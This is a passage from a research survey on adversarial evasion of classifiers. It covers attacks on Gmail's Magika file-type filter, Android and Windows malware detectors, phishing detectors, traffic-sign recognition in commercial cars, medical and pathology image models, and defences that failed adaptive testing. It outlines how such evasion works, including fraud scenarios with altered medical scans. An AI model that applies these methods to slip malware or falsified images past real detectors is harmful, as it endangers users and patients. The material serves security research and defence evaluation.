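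Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the version of Magika, a file-type classifier, that Gmail was using. They had Gmail's permission and sent files only to themselves. If Magika mistakes a file's type, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed for it, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the right scanner. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. That figure measures Magika's errors, not how much malware was delivered, but the researchers also got samples through the whole filter.

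Magika's designers never claimed that it would resist attack. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and an attacker with large resources must change 50 bytes to evade it 20% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the original version, because the researchers assumed when evaluating defences that Google keeps some details of the new model secret from the attacker.

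### Feedback and substitutes

The attack on Gmail was full-access, which is rare for a system in use. Google had published Magika as open-source software. Nasr and colleagues guessed that the public copy had the same weights as the one in Gmail, and confirmed it by sending a few files through Gmail and comparing the results.

Attackers can evade a classifier using only the outputs it returns. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models on the labels returned by classifiers that MetaMind, Amazon and Google hosted for customers. Adversarial examples made using the substitutes fooled MetaMind's classifier 84% of the time, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. These classifiers were easy targets because the services had trained them on handwritten digits that the researchers supplied. In 2018, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, a finished product,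 by estimating gradients from its scores. Panebianco and colleagues name Clarifai and api4ai among the image services that still return scores.

Other systems reveal almost nothing an attacker could use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real attacker can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detector and that nobody designs one to answer queries from outside. The measurements such a detector relies on are also closely linked, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely the way they could adjust the pixels of an image.

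Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Because the verdict depends on several layers and doesn't come back immediately, a spammer learns little from any one test message.

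### Malware and the query budget

Attacks on images usually have a limit, measured by a norm, on how much they can change the image, because a person decides what the image shows and might notice a large change. Nasr and colleagues point out that neither reason applies to malware. A file is malicious if it does something malicious, whatever it looks like, and changing 100 bytes isn't necessarily more obvious than changing 10. They still count the changed bytes, but only to measure how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

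The main constraint on a malware author is that the program must still work. When the author can only query the detector, the effort an attack takes is measured by the number of queries. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested Android malware detectors under both limits. The attacker saw only the label, "malicious" or "benign", and could make at most 20 queries per file. The attacker could only add code taken from harmless apps, which leaves the original behaviour intact.

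REPLICANT is a program that practises on a substitute detector, learning by trial and error which changes to make to a file and when to use a query. It then applies what it has learned to new files and a different detector. The researchers compared it with several older attacks, the strongest of which was APG, and with a version that chose its changes and queries at random.

| Attack | Success, matched setting | Average queries | Success, all settings | Average queries |
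|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

In the matched setting, the substitute and the target were the same type of detector, used the same file features and were trained on different files from the same year. The other column covers all 1,764 pairs of substitute and target, since seven types of detector, three sets of features and two training years give 42 possible detectors for each role. With a poorly matched substitute, REPLICANT needed roughly twice as many queries but still evaded the target most of the time.

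Random choice also worked well, with 59% of files evading detection across all settings. Much of the danger therefore comes from the supply of harmless code that an attacker can add. Learning how to use that code raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

The detectors came from the research literature and were not commercial products. McFadden and colleagues worked from each change's known effect on the features, so the claim that the files still run depends on how they selected the permitted changes. The result also depended on the definition of malware. In the main test, a file counted as malware if at least two engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, flagged it. When the researchers required four engines, REPLICANT's success rate across all settings rose to 94.1%.

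Commercial products have a similar weakness. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that examines the list of operating-system functions a Windows program declares it will use. The attacker could add entries to this list but not remove any. Adding 20 entries to each file reduced the share of malware caught from 87.5% to 30%.

The researchers then submitted real altered files to VirusTotal, and on average 54.5% fewer engines flagged them. At that rate, if 40 engines had flagged a file before the changes, about 18 would still flag it. The test covered only engines that examine a file without running it, so products that watch a program's behaviour might still catch the altered files.

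### Compression, detection and visibility

An image passes through other software, and may be seen by people, before or after it reaches a classifier. Panebianco and colleagues therefore set three conditions for an attack on an image service: its effect should survive JPEG compression, automatic detectors should not recognise the altered image, and people should not notice the change.

They tested SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack under these conditions, along with their own attack, ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE blurs its gradient estimates, which spreads each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels, and uses a substitute model to choose which parts of the image to alter. The target was a ResNet that stood in for a commercial service, and the task was again to get cats labelled as dogs.

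| Attack | Survived JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 of its score | Detector's AUC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 89% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 27% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 2% | 4% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1% | 5% | 0.73 | 82% |

An image "survived" if compression lowered its score for "dog" by less than 0.05. The AUC measures how well a detector separated altered images from originals by their frequency patterns. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from a survey in which 127 people rated how altered each picture looked.

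No attack was best on all three conditions. People rarely noticed SimBA-DCT's changes, but JPEG compression almost always weakened them. Square Attack's large blocks of colour survived compression more often but were easy for both people and software to detect.

Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE succeeds after compression for 89% of images, but that figure counts every image that lost less than 0.3 of its score. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image that loses 0.2 in compression may no longer get that label. The share of images that kept nearly all of their score, 19%, is a safer estimate of how many still worked.

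The perturbation limits were high, at about 26/255 for the compression and detection tests and 13/255 for the survey. But survey participants were asked to look for alterations, which few users of an image service would do. An attacker could also try to account for compression when designing the attack, as Expectation Over Transformation does for lighting and position.

### Traffic signs

A printed attack on a traffic sign has to work while the distance, angle and light change. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs that fooled a car in real driving conditions. Later papers also reported high success rates, but nearly all of them tested their attacks only on academic models or on a single car.

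Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three attacks on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each attack uses stickers on a real sign that are meant to stop the car from recognising it. The oldest attack is RP2, from 2018, and the others are SIB and FTE. The researchers had to rebuild all three because nobody had published the code.

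The researchers computed each of three attacks on two academic models. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, model and pair three times.

| Attack | Success in the original paper | Transfer in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
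| SIB | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, but neither attack could hide a speed-limit sign from it. FTE had by far the highest published transfer rate but failed on every car, so the published rates were poor predictors of success. Success here means that the car didn't display the sign to the driver when it should have, not that it drove through a junction.

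The tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, with the cars moving at 5 mph. The low speed may have helped the cars by giving them more time to detect each sign. Three runs are also too few to find an attack that works only occasionally.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. For example, an attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments works at all ten only 35% of the time.

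Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance of causing one at each of ten independent moments, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of older attacks that hide signs, this time including memory. Some that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

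Memory can't be the main reason for the failures with stop signs, though. Both successful attacks were on a car that has it, and every attack on the one car without it failed. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably matter too, but the manufacturers don't publish those models.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

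Researchers asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives blurred logos and added background patterns as examples.

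The argument from these cases is that an attacker chooses the easiest strategy that works, and blurring a logo is easier than running a gradient attack. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-place team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work people put in.

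Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that they don't, because a company that misses a malicious file may never find out how it got through. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* says that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients in network intrusion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support.

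Nasr and colleagues accept that an adversarial example is rarely the easiest way to reach an attacker's goal, but they think it was the easier route in Gmail's case. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, while misrouting a file took a published model and changes to 13 bytes. If an open-source component decides which checks a file receives, a defender can't assume that gradient-based attacks will stay impractical.

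Another objection is that simple changes, such as blurring a logo to get a phishing page past a detector, also count as evasion. Yuan and colleagues call such pages adversarial and tested whether they still deceive people. They told 470 participants that the study was about phishing and showed each of them 15 pages.

| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
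| Unaltered | 51% |
| Real pages that got past a commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory pages with added typing errors | 85% |
| Laboratory pages with other changes | 50% to 56% |

Participants spotted the real evasive pages more easily than unaltered ones, but still judged them legitimate in more than a third of their answers. They knew to look for phishing, so people in ordinary use would probably miss more. The comparison doesn't show that the evasive changes made the pages suspicious, because the unaltered versions were not of the same pages and came from an older collection.

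Yuan and colleagues say these pages got past the detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues say the detector's result was uncertain and experts had to decide. If the experts caught the pages, the evasion took up the company's staff time but may not have harmed any customers.

Some real phishing emails reach their targets. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) collected messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had got past every layer of security in place. The collection can't be used to calculate an evasion rate because it leaves out messages that the filters blocked and messages that nobody reported.

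### How often attacks happen

The dispute affects whether a defence is worth its cost in accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need a robust model, partly because attacks are unlikely and partly because changes elsewhere in the system often reduce the risk more cheaply. They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

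z = A × p.

If the ordinary model has an accuracy of 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the loss must be less than 0.01 points. The calculation leaves out the cost of training. It also favors the robust model by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is no less accurate on attacks than on other inputs.

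The answer changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. With c_a for the cost of an error on an attack and c_n for the cost of any other error, the models break even when

p × c_a × (A − z) = (1 − p) × c_n × z.

If an error on an attack does ten times as much harm as any other error, the robust model in the 1% example can lose up to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan, where an honest customer who gets one by mistake may pay it back but a fraudster may move the money abroad. The value of p is also hard to estimate from past data, because attackers who find an evasion that works are likely to use it more often.

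## Evasion of medical image classifiers

A medical image classifier labels a scan or photograph by whether it shows signs of a disease. Researchers have fooled many of these classifiers in experiments, sometimes with changes far smaller than the usual 8/255 limit. A wrong label could harm a patient or lead an insurer to pay the wrong amount, because insurers often pay doctors and hospitals according to the diagnosis. The damage from an attack could therefore be serious, but the chance of one depends on who can alter the images and whether an easier kind of fraud would work.

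### Attacks on three diagnostic classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues first posted the best-known experiment as a preprint in 2018. They built classifiers for three tasks that were among the most visible successes of medical deep learning: detecting diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes) serious enough to refer to a specialist, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and melanoma. The table gives each classifier's AUC for separating diseased from healthy images.

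| Task | Images | Training and test shares | AUC | AUC of published systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal photographs from a Kaggle competition | 88% and 12%, split by patient | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Pneumothorax | Chest X-rays from the ChestX-Ray14 collection | 85% and 15%, split by patient | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Melanoma | Magnified skin photographs from an international archive | 85% and 15% | 0.86 | 0.91 to 0.94 |

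Splitting by patient keeps images of the same person from appearing in both sets. All three classifiers were ResNet-50 networks that, like the published systems, started from ImageNet weights. They resembled clinical systems, but none was a product in use.

The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02, which is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the limited-access version, they computed the changes on a separately trained model with the same architecture and applied them to the target model. They also used a form of Expectation Over Transformation to make adversarial patches meant to work on any image. As a control, they made patches from real images that the model had assigned to the target class with the highest probability.

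| Attack | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, limited access | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, limited access | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under full-access PGD, the classifiers mislabelled every image, with an average confidence of 100%. In the limited-access tests, the attacker had guessed the architecture correctly, so the results are less general than they look. Even with that advantage, the skin classifier labelled more than a third of the PGD images correctly. The control patches did far less damage than the adversarial ones, so covering part of the image explains only a little of the adversarial patches' effect.

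A PGD attacker needs digital access to each image, while a patch could go in front of the camera.

### How small a change is enough

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, tested a range of smaller perturbation budgets on cancer images. They trained VGG16 networks to tell cancer from non-cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI scans. For comparison, they used two more networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

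| Budget ε | CT | Mammography | MRI | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 60.0% |

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.004 is about 1/255, or one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. A budget of 0.002 is half a level, so a file with 256 grey levels couldn't store the change. Medical scans often have thousands of grey levels, so they could store it.

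The attack was probably more effective than it appears in the table. At ε = 0.006, accuracy on mammography was 23.57%, exactly the share of unaltered mammograms that the network got wrong. The MRI accuracy, 6.36%, also matches the error rate on unaltered scans. With two classes, an attack that reverses every answer produces this match because it corrects the answers that were already wrong. An attacker who left the misclassified images unaltered would have brought accuracy close to zero.

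The CT and mammography networks misclassified about a quarter of unaltered images, so many images probably lay close to the class boundary before any attack. This weakens the comparison with CIFAR-10, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the MRI network was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images and still lost far more accuracy under attack.

Joel and colleagues also tried adversarial training, with PGD images making up half of each training batch. At ε = 0.002, accuracy on altered images rose from 26.9% to 67.7% for CT, from 27.7% to 63.4% for mammography and from 24.3% to 87.2% for MRI. The abstract lists these gains beside the results for ε = 0.004, but the undefended figures are for 0.002. The defended networks were still less accurate on altered images than the undefended networks were on clean ones, and the benefit shrank as ε increased.

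Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, offer two reasons why attacks on medical images need smaller changes. Like Finlayson and colleagues, they studied retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Some of these images have complex biological textures, which create large regions of high gradient, where a small change has a big effect on the loss. The more important reason, in their view, is that the networks are too large for the task. Networks designed to sort everyday photographs into many classes have far more capacity than they need to choose among a few diagnoses, and this can make the loss rise very steeply around each image.

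Evidence on network size is mixed. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared adversarially trained networks of different depths. The small ResNet-8 was more robust on chest X-rays and skin images, as Ma and colleagues' explanation would predict, but the much larger ResNet-50 was more robust on OCT images, which are cross-sectional scans of the retina.

### Why altered images can be easy to detect

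Although smaller changes can fool medical image classifiers, Ma and colleagues found that software could easily recognise the altered images. They trained simple detectors on the values the diagnostic network computes internally for altered and unaltered images. The detectors reached an AUC above 0.98 against all four attacks tested, including FGSM and PGD.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to changes outside the lesion. A diagnosis depends mainly on the lesion, such as a mole, but an ordinary attack alters the whole image. The changes elsewhere give the network internal values that rarely occur with normal images.

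An attacker could respond by changing only the lesion. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a separate network to outline the lesion, then changes only the pixels inside it. The attack also penalises changes to the image's texture, to make the result harder to notice. A detector that relies on disturbances outside the lesion would have less evidence to use. The result above 0.98 therefore applies to attacks that spread over the whole image and aim only to fool the diagnostic network, and it may not hold for attacks designed to avoid detection.

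### One pattern for pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue. Developers of pathology software increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of tissue images. It turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and developers train small classifiers on these features for particular tasks. Many products could therefore share the same network and its weaknesses.

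Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a single noise pattern to add to any tissue image. They used an open model called UNI2-h and 900 sample images, and the search took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Like the universal patterns for ImageNet, theirs stays the same for every image, but it attacks the features instead of the labels. If f(x) is the list of features for image x and v is the pattern, PGD looks for the v that minimises the average of

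f(x) · f(x + v) / (‖f(x)‖ × ‖f(x + v)‖).

This is the cosine similarity between an image's features before and after the change. When it is low, the altered image's features point in a very different direction from the original's, and a classifier trained on normal features can't use them properly. The attacker doesn't need labels and doesn't need to know which classifier will use the features. Because the attack has no target label, the classifier's probabilities spread over many wrong classes.

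While searching for the pattern, the researchers randomly hid parts of it and switched off some of the network's attention, the mechanism that relates parts of an image to each other. Without these steps, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h but less to other models.

The researchers tested the pattern on a separate set of 7,180 images from 50 other patients. The task was to sort colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as tumour, fat and normal lining.

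| Foundation model | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to make the pattern | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random guessing among nine classes would be right about 11% of the time, so the classifier based on UNI2-h did little better than chance. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on any model. The pattern transferred less well to new kinds of tissue, lowering accuracy by only about 20% on a second collection with images of six tumour types.

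A pattern made for one particular image reduced accuracy on such images to 0%, but accuracy on other images stayed at 95%.

The budget was 20 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 20 times the 0.004 in the cancer experiment. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but measurements by Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, cast doubt on this. They used SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, and treated changes as imperceptible if the score was at least 0.85. On colorectal tissue, attacks scored 0.86 with a budget of 0.03 and 0.70 with a budget of 0.05. SSIM depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size, and it doesn't replace a test with pathologists, but a change of 0.078 is probably visible to someone who looks closely.

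The experiment also used small squares of tissue, while many diagnostic systems combine thousands of them from a whole slide. Wang and colleagues expect such systems to fail too, because they rely on the same features, but leave testing this to future work.

### The case that medicine is especially exposed

Finlayson and colleagues argue that attackers in medicine have unusually strong motives and good opportunities. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, repeated this warning and proposed that regulators check how well medical devices that use machine learning resist adversarial attacks.

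Healthcare providers and insurers could both profit from evading medical image classifiers. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", choosing the diagnosis codes that bring the highest payment. The preprint predicts that insurers will require a classifier's confirmation of some diagnoses before they pay. A dermatologist who wanted to bill for unnecessary surgery could then alter skin images to get that confirmation. Insurers could also alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for operations.

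Drug trials might offer attackers even larger rewards. The median revenue from a new cancer drug was as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval, according to a study the preprint cites. If regulators let a classifier measure tumours on trial scans, a company could alter the scans to make its drug look effective.

These figures show a motive for fraud in general, but not for evasion attacks, which benefit an attacker only where a classifier's output determines a payment or an approval. Finlayson and colleagues present their scenarios as hypothetical.

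Doctors often disagree about what an image shows, so an attacker could alter only borderline cases, where a reviewer would have trouble proving the classifier wrong. The three-classifier experiment didn't test this, because it attacked whole test sets. Joel and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they removed the 20% of images whose labels changed most easily under attack, clean accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. By these figures, the removed fifth contained about 85% of the MRI network's errors. Images that the network gets wrong thus tend to be among the easiest to attack, although they may not be the ones that doctors dispute.

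Hospitals take medical images in a standard way, with fixed positions and exposures, so an attack that alters the digital file needn't survive the changes in angle and lighting that defeat many attacks on traffic signs. The standard format also helps the defender, because unusual images are easier to recognise when normal ones look alike. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using it to design defences.

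Most medical classifiers at the time used one of a few ImageNet networks, which should help attacks transfer. In the experiment, attacks did transfer between networks with the same architecture, though far from completely on skin images. Foundation models give more reason to expect transfer, because an attacker can now download the actual weights that a product may be built on. But nearly half of the predictions based on Prov-GigaPath survived the pattern from UNI2-h.

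Hospitals are also slow to update their software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a catalogue of diagnosis codes published in 1978, although a revision had come out in 1990. Such a standard is hard to change because billing and record systems all depend on it. Replacing one classifier might be much easier, but the preprint gives no figures for that.

### Whether doctors would notice

Finlayson and colleagues judged their PGD changes to be imperceptible but did not report testing this with doctors. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that a radiologist viewing such an image will still see the original anatomy. If the classifier reports cancer in a clearly healthy breast, the mismatch may alert the radiologist even when the change itself is invisible. This protection depends on a doctor reviewing the image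 and being confident enough to overrule the software. It is weakest for borderline cases and absent where software makes the diagnosis alone. In April 2018, US regulators approved the first image classifier for use without a clinician's input.

Zhou and colleagues tested a different attack, which changes the diagnosis that the image appears to show. They used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. They had trained the target classifier on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It misclassified the altered images in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases that it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting them worked in 209 of 319.

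Five breast radiologists then judged whether each image in a set was real or altered, with half of the set altered. Individual radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. In ordinary work, they would probably catch fewer, because nobody would have asked them to look for fakes. On the other hand, the researchers had reduced the resolution of the images, and the radiologists did not have the patients' medical histories or earlier scans.

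After some training with pairs of real and altered images, two of the five radiologists became significantly worse at recognising real mammograms. The study measured only whether the radiologists could spot fakes, not what diagnosis they would have made.

### Whether an easier fraud would do

Someone able to alter a hospital image could instead replace it with one from a patient who has the disease, but a substitution is often easier to detect. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could catch many substitutions by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or by searching for the same body under another name. These checks wouldn't catch an adversarial example, because a small change leaves the identifying details in place.

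The reply applies only to insurers that run such checks, which the preprint describes as something that could be built. New patients also have no earlier images to compare. The checks would mainly stop a fraudster who needs many images, because each substitute must come from a person whose images the insurer hasn't seen.

An attacker can also edit the content of an image. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) argues that small adversarial changes are more feasible, and so more likely, because they are guaranteed to look realistic, while other manipulations can have unpredictable effects. The mammogram study weakens this argument, because its GAN images fooled the classifier most of the time and every radiologist failed to identify a substantial share of them. Unlike an invisible change, an edited image can also mislead a doctor about the diagnosis.

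Many frauds require no image, such as billing for a procedure that never took place or choosing a more expensive code. The preprint gives the example of a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures before going to prison, and who had no classifier to fool. An evasion attack would become worthwhile for someone like him only after insurers had made the simpler methods difficult.

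### Attacks on real patients

None of these studies documents a real evasion attack on a patient's images. *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, a Cosmos report on the *Science* article, says the article's authors knew of no such attack in healthcare. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of those authors worked, wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. Apruzzese and colleagues later searched the AI Incident Database and found no case either.

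The experiments described here also did not test products in clinical use, only public foundation models and models that researchers had trained themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved products that read mammograms, and *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* names Transpara and MammoScreen as examples. The results make it likely that approved products have similar weaknesses, but they do not show how much access an attacker would need or which of a product's other checks would interfere with an attack.

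Attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of every image they take, so that investigators can check whether an image has changed since the device recorded it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hash wouldn't expose a patch on the camera's lens, because the patch would already be in the original image.

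## Telling real robustness from apparent robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because it shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks. Certified methods give a lower limit, but it is often far below the true figure.

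Defences are much harder to confirm than to refute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A simple case is a classifier that rounds its input:

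f(x) = g(round(x)).

Here g is an ordinary classifier, and round moves each pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels (0, 17, 34, ..., 255). A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 120 rounds to 119 and 128 rounds to 136, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can still change the value g receives by 17.

The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when classifying the image and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works because the rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient computed without the rounding still points in a useful direction.

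A model can also mask its gradients by accident. Suppose a classifier gives a picture scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". Multiplying every score by 200 never changes a label, but it brings the probability of "cat" to within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1. The computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers trained on images of ballots and traces them to this kind of rounding.

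### Defences that failed on retesting

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to full-access attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which had one of three causes.

| Cause | Why the gradient is useless | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful gradient | BPDA |
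| Random gradients | The defence alters the image or network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable | Average the gradient over many random draws, as in Expectation Over Transformation |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence repeats a computation many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | Search over a different variable that avoids the repeated computation |

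The researchers completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on masking, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack budget of about 8/255.

These results led more researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The attacker looks for weak points, chooses a loss that should be high when the attack succeeds, and picks a method for increasing it. If the attack fails, the attacker works out why and tries again.

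A defence can appear much more robust when the attacker doesn't know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, robust accuracy was 40.0% when attackers didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when they did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops were larger than the margins of error.

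Many designers' own adaptive attacks were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general.

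The attacks used only known techniques. The table counts how many of the thirteen defences illustrated each lesson.

| Lesson for the attacker | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any processing of the input | 7 |
| Find the one or two components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Choose a goal that is easier to pursue, such as a particular wrong label | 6 |
| Use a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success | 5 |
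| Try other search methods, including ones that need no gradient | 5 |
| If the defence includes adversarial training, check that it used a strong attack | 3 |

Designers often tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adjusting the attack to the new defence. Others chose a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even optimizing it perfectly could produce an image that the model still classified correctly.

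Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Language-model agents may change that. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether they can break image defences on their own, a task its designers considered hard but not intractable for the models of the time.

### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes time and skill, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

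| Attack | How it works | Problem it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with automatic step sizes | A badly chosen step size |
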